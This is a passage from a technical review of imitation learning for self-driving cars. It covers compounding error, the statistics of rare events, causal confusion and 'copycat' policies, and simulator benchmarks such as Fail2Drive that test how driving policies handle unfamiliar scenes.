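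In the proof's seemingly harmless examples, the expert is deterministic and acts smoothly, and the system is stable, so the effect of any single disturbance fades quickly. But the learner does not know exactly how the system responds to its actions. There are two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell them apart. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well will keep amplifying its own small errors in at least one of the two systems.

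The two results are compatible because they define a correctly copied action differently. Foster and colleagues count a step as correct only if the policy matches the expert exactly. This makes sense for a choice from a short list, such as the next word or "brake", "coast" and "accelerate", where a well-trained policy can get every item right. But if a policy predicts a steering angle of 2.01 degrees when the expert chose 2.00, the step counts as wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can get arbitrarily close to a smooth function and still differ from it slightly almost everywhere. By the exact-match measure, its error e is 1, so T²e is larger than the length of the drive and Foster and colleagues' guarantee gives no useful limit. Rounding the angles to a fixed list does not necessarily help, because the rounding errors can also grow.

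The exponential result describes the worst case and does not predict how cars will behave. It shows that problems with exponential growth exist, but not that lane keeping is one of them. For stable systems, it applies only to policies that react smoothly to the current state alone and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For unstable systems, every method that learns only from the expert's recordings has exponential growth in some cases.

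Changing the policy or the data can limit compounding error. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that in stable systems it is enough to use action chunking, which means predicting a sequence of actions and carrying it out without new observations, as long as the sequence is long enough. A planned path resembles such a sequence, but a car that replans with every new image loses much of the benefit. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives another explanation for why chunking helps. A policy that predicts each action from an earlier state, without committing to a whole sequence, gets the same theoretical reduction in compounding error.

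For systems that are not stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data includes the expert's corrections of small deviations. In one simulated running task, this worked about as well as more elaborate methods that repeatedly consult the expert. The noise adds data near the expert's usual path, so it could teach a car to return to the middle of its lane, but it would not produce an example of a fully blocked road.

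### When the shift can be repaired without an expert

All these results depend on whether the demonstrations cover the states that the policy reaches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, therefore advises engineers to check data coverage, training choices and distribution shift before blaming supervised learning itself for imitation failures. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels of difficulty based on coverage.

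In the "easy" regime, the network can represent the expert's policy, so with enough data its error falls to zero and no errors remain to compound. Spencer and colleagues found that popular imitation learning benchmarks fall in this regime and that plain behaviour cloning does very well on them. This is a reason for caution about good results on standard simulated robots, including some that Foster and colleagues report.

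In the "hard" regime, the network cannot represent the expert exactly, and the learner can reach states that the expert never visits, so recorded driving never shows how to recover from them. The quadratic penalty is then unavoidable in the worst case, unless the learner can consult the expert.

The "Goldilocks" regime lies in between. The network is imperfect, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner is in a state to how often the expert is. If the learner spends 3% of its time near the edge of the lane and the expert spends 0.03% there, C is at least 100. For behaviour cloning, the extra cost is at most TCue, or T²e if that is smaller, where u is again the cost of one wrong action. As with e/p, the average error can be small even when the error is large in states the expert seldom visited, and that large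 error does more damage if the learner spends much of its time in those states.

Spencer and colleagues proved that, in this middle regime, a simulator and the stored demonstrations are enough to bring the cost back to linear growth, without new input from the expert. The simulator shows which states the policy reaches, and training can then correct for the mismatch, for example by giving more weight to the few demonstrations from similar states. However, their analysis assumes unlimited data. With only a handful of such demonstrations, a weight of 100 also amplifies anything unusual about them, such as a driver looking at a phone.

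They suspect that many real problems are of this middle kind, which is plausible for small drifts within a lane. They also argue that the same feedback explains much of what other researchers call causal confusion, in which a policy relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

A blocked road does not fit well into any of the three regimes. These theorems assume that the policy drives in the same world where the expert recorded the demonstrations, so only the policy's own actions can lead it to unfamiliar states. In the Fail2Drive test, the blockage came from a change in the world rather than an earlier mistake by TransFuser++, so C was infinite before the policy did anything. A policy could therefore satisfy every guarantee described so far on its training roads and still drive into the hay bales.

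### The statistics of rare events

Even when the data contain rare events, those events are hard to learn from and to test on. Liu and Feng (2022) analysed the learning problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Each training step uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which determines how the network's weights change. Liu and Feng assume that the gradients of routine examples cancel out on average, while those of rare, safety-critical examples do not. Under this assumption, routine examples add noise to the estimate but no signal.

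If a fraction p of the examples are rare, and gradients are equally large for rare and routine examples, the variance of the gradient estimate is at least 1/p times what it would be if training ignored the routine examples. That factor is about 3,300 at p = 0.0003 and a million at p = 0.000001. A developer would need that many times more data to estimate the gradient's direction equally well. Liu and Feng conclude that collecting more driving data is inefficient and suggest training on the rare events themselves. These should include near-misses as well as crashes, because the network has to learn what worked as well as what failed.

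The full factor of 1/p probably overstates the problem for behaviour cloning. Early in training, the gradients from routine examples do not cancel out, because the network is still learning to drive from them. Once it has learned routine driving well, these gradients may average out to nearly zero, but by then they also tend to be small and add less noise. The two assumptions are therefore unlikely to hold fully at the same time. The model also leaves out shared structure between routine and rare cases. For example, learning ordinary stops may help the network learn emergency stops. The argument seems stronger for reinforcement learning with a collision penalty, where an uneventful mile may carry almost no information about how to avoid a crash.

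Testing raises a similar problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety on the road. If a car has a probability F of a fatal failure in each mile, the chance of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a tester needs enough failure-free miles to bring this chance down to 5%, so

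n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. With this value for F, n is about 275 million miles, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, long enough for roughly 96 deaths to occur.

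Larger fleets shorten the time in proportion. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks. But the result would apply only to the software that drove those miles, so it would be weaker evidence after a substantial update. It would also be an average over all driving, so the software could be weak in one kind of emergency even if the average were good, just as e can be small when e_rare is large.

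The same formula applies to testing one kind of emergency separately. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 100 encounters, a tester needs about 300 encounters in a row without a failure. At the SHRP 2 rates for drivers aged 35 to 54, 300 rear-end near-crashes would take about 4 million miles of driving, and 300 head-on near-crashes would take about 600 million. The rates for a policy would differ because it makes different mistakes than human drivers do, but for the rarer kinds of emergency, a tester would almost certainly have to stage the encounters rather than wait for them.

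## Experiments on misleading cues: causal confusion

A policy can fail even where its training data cover the situation well, because it has learned the wrong reason for the expert's action. Researchers call this causal confusion, and since 2019 they have produced it deliberately by adding a misleading cue to otherwise unchanged training data. Such a cue usually predicts the expert's action during steady driving but fails when the right action suddenly changes, as it always does in an emergency.

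### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, which uses an imagined car. Two identical networks learn from the same drives. One is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded actions well, but the first has learned to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because nobody has braked yet, so the car keeps going. The second network drives better despite having less information, because it had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

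The light is an effect of braking, so it may seem odd that it predicts braking at all. The causal diagram in the paper explains why. Reduced to this example, it has two branches:

- previous scene and previous action → brake light now
- previous scene and previous action → pedestrian in the road now → expert brakes now

The light does not cause the expert to brake, but both result from earlier events. If a pedestrian was in the road a moment ago, the expert was already braking, so the light is on. The pedestrian is probably still there, so the expert keeps braking. The correlation also holds in demonstrations that the developer sets aside for validation, so a validation score cannot reveal that the policy relies on the light. The correlation no longer holds when the policy drives, because the light then depends on the policy's own previous action.

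An intervention would expose this confusion. The expert would not brake if someone switched the light on by hand, but would brake at once if a pedestrian were put in the road. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that predicts the expert's response to every such intervention must have identified the true causes.

Recorded data alone may not be enough to find those causes. The paper demonstrates this on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. The previous action, which was not a cause, shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action, while one of the two true causes shared only 0.377 bits. A standard statistical test measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. On that test, all three variables fell below 0.03 bits, as if nothing caused the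 expert's action, because the present state follows almost entirely from the previous state and action.

### Same network, same demonstrations, one extra cue

De Haan and colleagues then trained pairs of networks on three Atari games, MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot. The two networks in each pair had the same design and learned from the same demonstrations, but one also received the expert's previous action as input. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every network reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. When the networks had to act, those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the previous action had a lower validation error than the other network but played worse.

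Misleading cues can also arise without researchers adding them. Park, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, found that a network trained to imitate Pong players used the score display to predict their moves. It played badly whether or not the score was visible, while a network trained with the score masked out played well in both cases.

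De Haan and colleagues reprint the clearest comparison for driving from a 2019 study by Dequan Wang and others. Two policies with the same architecture learned to drive from overhead images in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but one also received the car's own recent positions.

| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
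| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with more information predicted the expert better, but it drove little more than half as far and collided almost twice as often. The collision counts vary too much to be strong evidence alone, but this policy did worse on all three driving measures. Wang's team had also added noise to the expert's driving during recording, a common protection against drift, but this did not prevent the problem. A related mismatch appears in tests on recorded real driving, where some planners score well using little more than the car's own speed.

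### Searching through possible causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy for every possible set of causes and then find out by experiment which set works:

1. Describe each observation by n separate variables. For Atari games, another network first compresses the screen into 30 or 50 numbers.
2. Treat each variable as either a cause of the expert's action or a nuisance. This gives 2ⁿ candidate causal graphs, or about a billion for 30 variables.
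3. Train one network to cover all of them. At each training step, choose a graph at random, blank out the variables it excludes, tell the network which ones are missing, and train it to predict the expert's action from the rest.
4. Intervene, either by letting the policy act under different graphs and recording its total reward, or by asking the expert about states where the graphs disagree most.
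5. Use linear regression to estimate how much each variable helps, try the promising graphs more often, and keep the best one.

On MountainCar and the hopping robot, this procedure identified the true causes after a few dozen trial runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the number in the corner. Asking the expert worked on the two simple tasks but not on the Atari games.

The method needs variables that separate causes from nuisances. When the team mixed the MountainCar variables so that each new variable combined all the original ones, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. Camera images of a street do not come with separated variables. Trial runs are also a problem on real roads, because some of the candidate policies are causally confused. De Haan and colleagues did not test the method on driving.

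### NoCrash and the inertia problem

Codevilla and colleagues looked for causal confusion in a more realistic setting. They built a test called NoCrash in the CARLA simulator, with 25 routes on empty streets, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. The policies trained in one town under four kinds of weather, and the tests added a second town and two new kinds of weather. The expert was a program that had access to the position of every car and pedestrian. It drove at about 35 km/h and never changed lanes or overtook.

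In the familiar town and weather, the best policy completed 97% of routes on empty streets but only about 42% in dense traffic. In the new town with new weather, its completion rate fell from about 90% to 24%.

The researchers also found a failure they call the inertia problem, in which the car stops, for instance at a red light, and never starts again. In a 30-second stop recorded at ten images a second, the expert stays put in 299 images and pulls away in one. The policy also receives the car's speed, so it can match the expert in almost all of these images by learning that zero speed means no throttle. When the policy is driving, that rule keeps a stopped car from moving again.

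More data can make this worse, because a larger set of similar drives contains many more stationary cars but little more variety. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the percentage of routes completed by a policy trained on 10 hours of driving, then by one trained on 100 hours.

| Test conditions | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3 / 96.3 | 83.3 / 87.3 | 42.7 / 41.7 |
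| New weather | 98.7 / 98.7 | 77.3 / 80.0 | 47.3 / 38.0 |
| New town | 66.0 / 72.3 | 49.7 / 49.0 | 23.0 / 21.0 |
| New town and weather | 90.7 / 55.3 | 56.7 / 42.7 | 24.7 / 12.7 |

The 10-hour policy did better than the 100-hour policy in eight of the twelve cells, but in four of those by two points or less. The difference was clear in the bottom row and in dense traffic under new weather. On empty streets in the bottom row, the 100-hour policy ran out of time on 42% of routes, compared with 4% for the 10-hour policy. The 100-hour policy mostly failed there because it stopped moving, and it was no more likely to hit things.

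Two further results make it unsafe to conclude that extra data are harmful in general. Both policies in the table started from a network that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. When Codevilla and colleagues left out this pre-training, 100 hours of data gave the best success rates, although these were still lower than the pre-trained network's with less data. Results also depended heavily on chance, as retraining with a different random seed could change the success rate by up to 42%. Of two policies that differed only in their random seed, one tended to run into the cars ahead and the other kept stopping for no reason. In the table, the 10-hour policy oddly did much better on empty streets in the new town when the weather was also new.

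The fall from 97% to 42% is mostly separate from the inertia problem. In dense traffic under familiar conditions, the 10-hour policy ran out of time on only 1.3% of routes. It hit a pedestrian on 24%, another vehicle on 18% and something else on 13%. Causal confusion might still explain some of these collisions, if the policy kept moving because it was already moving, but testing that requires a different kind of experiment.

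### Policies that repeat their last action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named this form of confusion the "copycat problem" in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. It can arise when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy's input reveals the previous action. Two successive images are enough to reveal it, because they show how the car has just moved. Driving meets both conditions. In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) report that the controls barely changed from one step to the next in 68.8% of cases in the 100 hours of data that Codevilla and colleagues collected.

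A small example shows why training rewards copying. Suppose a one-minute recording contains 300 decisions, each either "drive" or "brake". The expert drives, brakes for a pedestrian at decision 101, holds the brake for ten seconds and then drives on. Compare two policies on this recording:

- The copycat repeats the expert's previous action. It is wrong at decision 101 and again when the expert releases the brake, so it makes 2 errors and agrees with the expert 99.3% of the time.
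- The attentive policy responds to the pedestrian but misreads 1% of images at random. It makes 3 errors and agrees 99.0% of the time.

Training that only counts errors selects the copycat policy, which repeats the previous action, over the attentive policy, which responds to the road scene. When the policies drive, the attentive policy occasionally makes a mistake lasting a fifth of a second, but it stops for the pedestrian. The copycat policy never brakes because it now repeats its own last action instead of the expert's, and that action was "drive".

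The follow-up by Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, turns this comparison into a general condition. Let ε be the fraction of moments at which the expert's action cannot be predicted from earlier actions, and count each as an error of 1 for the copycat. Training will prefer copying to the policy that drives best whenever

error of the best-driving policy on the demonstrations > ε

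In the example, 1% is greater than 0.67%. The authors acknowledge that the argument is not fully rigorous, because some third policy might beat both. By this argument, though, copying is more likely when driving is smoother, which lowers ε, and when images are harder or demonstrations are noisier, which raises the error on the left.

Real policies rarely copy the previous action completely. Suppose a policy sets its braking to 90% of the previous value plus 10% of what the scene requires, and full braking is suddenly needed. On the recording, the policy makes one large error, when the expert starts to brake. At the next decision, the expert's previous action is already full braking, so the prediction is correct. When the policy drives, it builds on its own previous values, so its first three braking levels are 10%, 19% and 27%. At five decisions a second, it takes 1.2 seconds after the first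 response to pass half braking and 4.2 seconds to reach 90%. If full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second squared, an expert at 50 km/h stops within about 12 metres, while the policy travels about 15 metres before it reaches half braking.

Emergencies hardly affect the error rate ε. If a policy made five decisions a second and met near-crashes at the rate found in the 100-Car study, missing one sudden change of action in each near-crash would add only about one error per million decisions. Traffic lights and queues cause far more changes, so training discourages copying the previous action much more strongly there than in emergencies.

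### Evidence that real policies copy

If a policy copies its previous actions, its next action should be easier to predict from them than the expert's next action is from the expert's previous ones. In 2020 Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated robots, using policies that saw the current and previous observations. The prediction error was lower for the policy than for the expert on all six robots, and about eight times lower on the hopping robot. Some policies trained to control a running robot never started to move it. Yet in five of the six tasks, the policy that saw two observations earned more reward than a policy that saw only one, so copying can reduce the benefit of seeing the past without eliminating it.

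Chuang and colleagues tested driving policies in CARLA at moments when the car was moving and the policy would have kept going. They replaced all the past images with copies of the current one, which made the car seem to be standing still but left the road ahead unchanged. An ordinary policy that takes past images as input switched to stopping in 41% of these cases. This is strong evidence that the policy uses the car's apparent motion as a cue. Some of the 41% may have another explanation, though, because a car standing on an open road for no reason is unusual in the training data.

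Wen and colleagues (2021) measured where the errors occur. They trained a small network to predict each action from previous actions alone, and labeled the 10% of moments where it did worst as change points. On held-out demonstrations, they compared each driving policy's error at change points with its error elsewhere. All policies in this table also received the car's speed. The ratios and shares are calculated from the paper's figures in the same way as R and S, but with prediction error in place of failures.

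| Policy | Error at change points | Error elsewhere | Ratio | Share of error at change points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 4.22 | 1.16 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Image history | 4.81 | 1.02 | 4.7 | 34% |
| Image history, change points weighted more | 3.73 | 1.29 | 2.9 | 24% |

Errors concentrate when the expert changes action, and more so when the policy sees past images. But the policy that sees only one image still has a ratio of 3.6, so copying from past images cannot be the whole reason. Changes of action may be harder to predict. The paper's examples are turns and red lights, which are ordinary events. The finding plausibly extends to emergencies, but the experiment did not test this.

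### Remedies

One early remedy is speed prediction, which Codevilla and colleagues built into their best policy. During training, the network also estimates the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to detect free space, curves and traffic lights instead of relying on the speed reading. In the new town and weather, speed prediction raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and did not start moving again.

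Wen and colleagues (2020) remove information about the previous action from the policy's internal features. They train a second network to predict that action from the features, and train the policy to change the features until the prediction fails. The second network also receives the current action, so that training doesn't push the policy to discard information the two actions share. On the hopping robot, a version using only this technique had more than ten times the prediction error of ordinary cloning on held-out data, but earned over twice the reward. The method did not work well on camera images.

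The 2021 remedy gives the change points five times the normal weight in training and leaves the network unchanged. In dense CARLA traffic, this raised success from 33% to 43% for policies that saw a history of images. A policy that saw only one image also reached 43%, so the reweighting removed the harm done by the history but did not make the history an advantage. A history did help when the researchers withheld the car's speed from all policies. Success was then 9% with one image, 26% with a history, and 37% with a history and reweighting.

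Reweighting has limits that matter for rare events. When the weights were too large, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Wen and colleagues also warn that the method would emphasise wrongly recorded actions, because these also look like change points. Reweighting would similarly emphasise a distracted driver looking up and braking late, because the late braking is a sharp change of action.

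Chuang and colleagues split their network into two parts to separate the two uses of the past. One takes the image history and learns to predict only the change in the expert's action. The other takes the current image and the first part's features, and outputs the action. They compared this design with earlier remedies in dense traffic in the training town, without providing the speed reading.

| Method | Routes completed out of 100 |
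|---|---|
| One image | 13 |
| Image history | 34 |
| Removing information about the previous action | 31 |
| Hiding past images at random, as in the ChauffeurNet planner | 36 |
| Weighting change points more | 42 |
| DAgger with 150,000 expert labels | 43 |
| Predicting the change in action | 52 |

In the faked-history test, their policy stopped without reason in 16% of cases, compared with 41% for the ordinary history policy and 23% for the reweighted one. The three policies ranked in the same order on driving performance, which supports the idea that copying was causing some of the failures. But the best method still failed on almost half of the routes.

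Other remedies target misleading objects in the image. During training, Park, Seo and colleagues hide randomly chosen groups of image parts that look alike, such as every piece of the score display, so that the policy cannot depend on any one kind of object. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on screen, this raised the average score from 73% to 106%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%.

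In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where human experts looked during 71 minutes of simulated driving and trained the policy's image features to be most active in the same places. The policy does not need gaze data when it drives. On ten driving tasks that the team chose because they seemed likely to cause causal confusion, the method improved on ordinary cloning by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones. The 76% in the abstract compares this gain with the gain from the next-best method. The team trained only one policy per method, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

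Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their method does not address copying over time. It also depends on attentive experts, and the researchers discarded any drive in which the driver was distracted. Data from real emergencies would be harder to use, since many of the drivers Sarkar and colleagues examined were looking away as the danger developed. Gaze data from those seconds would train a policy to ignore the vehicle ahead.

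### Is confusion the main cause, or missing data?

Failures in rare situations could also occur because the training data contain too few examples of those situations, or too little information about them. If causal confusion is the main cause, policies should fail when the correct action changes, in familiar situations as well as unfamiliar ones, and removing the misleading cue should help without any new data. If missing data are the main cause, failures should be concentrated in unfamiliar situations, and a policy without access to the cue should fail there too.

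Several results are hard to explain without causal confusion. In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues, the demonstrations were identical and only the cue differed. Cars stalled on empty streets, even though starting and stopping are routine there. Reweighting the recordings improved driving without adding new ones.

Other results point to missing data or missing information. A policy given only one image and the car's speed cannot copy from past images, yet it failed on 57% of routes in dense traffic. Without the speed reading, its success rate fell from 43% to 9%, because a single image does not show how fast anything is moving. Codevilla and colleagues noticed that their policy reacted better to cars whose model and colour were more common in the training data. That pattern looks much more like the result of too few examples than of copying.

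Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021) provide a useful test in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, although they present their results as a success for causal reasoning. Their system described the surrounding traffic with 128 variables and kept only the two it found helpful for predicting the car's future speed, both related to the vehicle in front. A small network sets the speed from these two, while an existing imitation-trained planner chooses the path. In the training town, the original planner stalled on 40% of tasks and collided on 25%. The new system stalled on 6% and collided on 14%.

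The team also tested a version that used all 128 variables instead of selecting the causal ones. It stalled on 4% of tasks and collided on 18%, for a total failure rate of 22%, compared with 20% for the full system. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the design, such as the separate module for speed. Selection mattered more when the researchers adapted both versions to another town with only 100 examples. The total failure rate there was 29% with selection and 38% without it. Ignoring irrelevant variables may therefore help most when a policy has few examples, which suggests that causal confusion and missing data make each other worse.

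The two accounts also overlap in principle. A brake light misleads a network only because the demonstrations contain so few moments when the light doesn't match the need to brake. Every sudden stop contains one such moment, just before the driver presses the pedal, when the light is still off. With enough of these moments, or enough weight on them, a network can learn to respond to the pedestrian instead of the light. Causal confusion is in this sense a shortage of a particular kind of example, and it can persist in a dataset with plenty of pedestrians and braking.

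On this evidence, causal confusion does cause failures and is probably the main cause of stalling, but it has not been shown to be the main cause of collisions. None of these driving experiments staged a range of emergencies while varying the misleading cue and the number of training examples separately. The fully blocked road in Fail2Drive fits the missing-data account better, because training included no such road. But a policy may also have learned in training that an obstacle, or the cones and construction signs around it, means there is a way past.

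## Simulator tests built around unfamiliar situations

In a simulator, researchers can stage a rare situation whenever they like and repeat it with a single change. The fully blocked road comes from one such test, Fail2Drive, which appeared in April 2026. Its main finding is that learned policies tend to continue driving as usual when an unfamiliar scene requires a different response. But in November 2026, researchers reported that leading policies also fail most ordinary turns in realistic simulators.

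### One hundred pairs of routes

Most CARLA benchmarks test a policy on the same kinds of staged events it trained on, so a high score may come from memorisation. To measure how much performance depends on familiarity, Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair contains either plain driving or a standard CARLA event, such as a pedestrian stepping out. The other has the same location, road layout and traffic but one unfamiliar element, such as a deer in place of the pedestrian. If a policy does well on the first route and badly on the second, the unfamiliar element is the likely cause.

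The unfamiliar elements come in 17 classes, which form four groups:

- New behaviour: an obstacle or a wall blocks the whole road, pedestrians walk along the lane, or someone crosses while the car is passing a construction site.
- Unfamiliar obstacles to steer round: cars parked at odd angles, construction sites with parts missing, and objects that are never obstacles in standard CARLA.
- Unfamiliar things to brake for: animals, partly covered stop signs, a braking car without brake lights, an ordinary car that ignores the right of way, and pedestrians who emerge from behind unusual objects.
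- Harmless distractions: construction work outside the car's lane, crowds on the pavement, objects with enough room to pass, and pictures of a child or a red light.

The next table gives the percentage of routes that each policy completed successfully, averaged over three runs. The last column is the failure ratio, with the unfamiliar routes counted as the rare situations.

| Policy | Ordinary routes | Unfamiliar routes | Relative fall | Failure ratio |
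|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% | 1.1 |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% | 1.1 |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% | 1.1 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% | 1.5 |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% | 2.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% | 1.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% | 2.8 |
| Hand-written expert | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% | 1.6 |

The success rate of the seven learned policies fell by 22.8% on average. This is a relative fall, equal to about 15 percentage points.

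The expert in the last row is a program whose success fell by only 1.8%, so nearly all the unfamiliar routes have a solution. It cannot be compared fairly with the learned policies, because it reads the exact state of the simulator and the researchers extended its rules to cover these scenes. Its failure on a route also does not prove the route impossible. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine sticking out into the lane. The expert hit it in every run, although measurements showed there was always room to pass.

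The failure ratios are low partly because these policies fail so often on ordinary routes. PlanT 2.0 failed 15% of them, so its ratio could not have exceeded 6.7 even if it had failed every unfamiliar route. Many of the ordinary routes also contain a staged event, which makes them harder than everyday driving. The ratios might be much higher if the baseline were uneventful driving.

### Which changes did the most damage

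Gerstenecker and colleagues looked more closely at the four policies that did best on ordinary routes. They scored each policy by the harmonic mean of its success rate and its CARLA driving score, so a policy needs to do well on both to score high. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. The table shows how the combined score changed from the ordinary routes to the unfamiliar ones.

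| Unfamiliar element | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Obstacles to steer round | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Things to brake for | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Harmless distractions | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

The rows are not fully comparable. In the braking group, the ordinary route contains a familiar version of the same event, so the fall in score measures the effect of unfamiliarity. In the new-behaviour group, the ordinary route lacks the blockage or the pedestrian, so the 53.6% fall also includes the difficulty of having to respond at all. In the steering group, the policies were already doing badly with standard obstacles. On the unfamiliar routes, average scores for new behaviour and steering were almost the same, at 39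 and 41.

### Driving on when the car should stop

TransFuser++ had the smallest fall at the fully blocked road, 26.7%, but still did not stop reliably. PlanT 2.0 had the largest, 69.5%.

A harder version puts a large wall across the road, and in four out of five cases the wall shows a full-size picture of a road. All four policies' scores fell from about 100 to zero. SimLingo, which drives from one front camera and can describe its actions in words, planned a path along the printed road and detected a car in the picture. At another wall it tried to change lanes and crashed. The picture can't fully explain these failures, because TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures the wall as a solid surface, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use camera images.

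When pedestrians walked along the lane, a policy had to follow them slowly or overtake carefully. The policies often drove too close and hit pedestrians who paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of cases, and its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It planned to slow down, but its text output often referred to a car or cyclist that was not there.

Removing a familiar object could be just as disruptive. Removing the main warning sign from a construction site cut TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0, and removing the cones but leaving the sign cut PlanT 2.0's from 100 to 0. The PlanT 2.0 result is clearer evidence, because TransFuser++ already scored poorly on the complete site. SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56 without the sign. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore suspect that TransFuser++ had learned the lidar pattern of the standard site. When obstacles were made from other objects, all four policies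 scored between 11 and 23, even when the obstacles were large and clearly visible.

Braking transferred much better to unfamiliar situations. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs make them look somewhat like pedestrians, than to pigs and crocodiles. Some recorded failures were fairly harmless. For example, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios when snow, stickers or other textures covered part of the sign, because it stopped too far from the line.

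Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that policies in unfamiliar situations default to memorised driving patterns, typically lane-following, when they should stop or wait. This would also explain why harmless distractions did so little damage, since following the lane is the right response to them. The policies did sometimes overreact, but this did much less damage than failing to react. PlanT 2.0 swerved widely round a mailbox on the centre line, and both PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo drove about 10% slower in the distraction scenes.

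Not every policy follows this default. Bulat and colleagues parked a car on each side of a road and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. At the four widths they classed as blocked, TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11, while SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12. Since TransFuser++ did not stop reliably at Fail2Drive's blockages, its response seems to depend on what is in the way. But the policies that stopped for the parked cars rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic before turning left.

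This experiment also shows a weakness in the usual driving score. SimLingo averaged 52 at the blocked widths by pushing through, while the learned policies that stopped averaged about 40 because stopping left their routes unfinished. The problem should be smaller at Fail2Drive's blocked roads, where the obstacle disappears after 60 seconds and a waiting car can continue. Bulat and colleagues propose a measure that gives equal weight to passing cleanly where there is room and stopping where there is not. A car that always stops gets 0.50. Across their driving tests, the best learned policy reached 0.60 and the expert 0.74.

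Policies show the same tendency with real camera images. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes, directly in the ego vehicle's path and between half a second and two seconds ahead. They compared the plans of six recent driving models with and without the object, and most plans hardly changed. The best result was from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans were still unsafe. In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor wrote in their reasoning that the vehicle should slow or stop, but the braking they planned was usually too weak. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) ran a similar test on seven planners, and the best one responded to the hazard as required in only 21% of cases. Both tests are open-loop, so a planner gets no credit for reacting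 late, in its next plan.

These models did much worse at braking than the policies in Fail2Drive. One likely reason is that standard CARLA routes include staged pedestrians who step into the road, whereas recordings of everyday driving contain few such events. After Theodoridis and colleagues briefly trained one model further on edited scenes, it braked far more often, even for animals, which were absent from that training. This suggests that the model could already detect obstacles and had mostly lacked examples of braking for them.

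### How a rigid demonstrator creates bad habits

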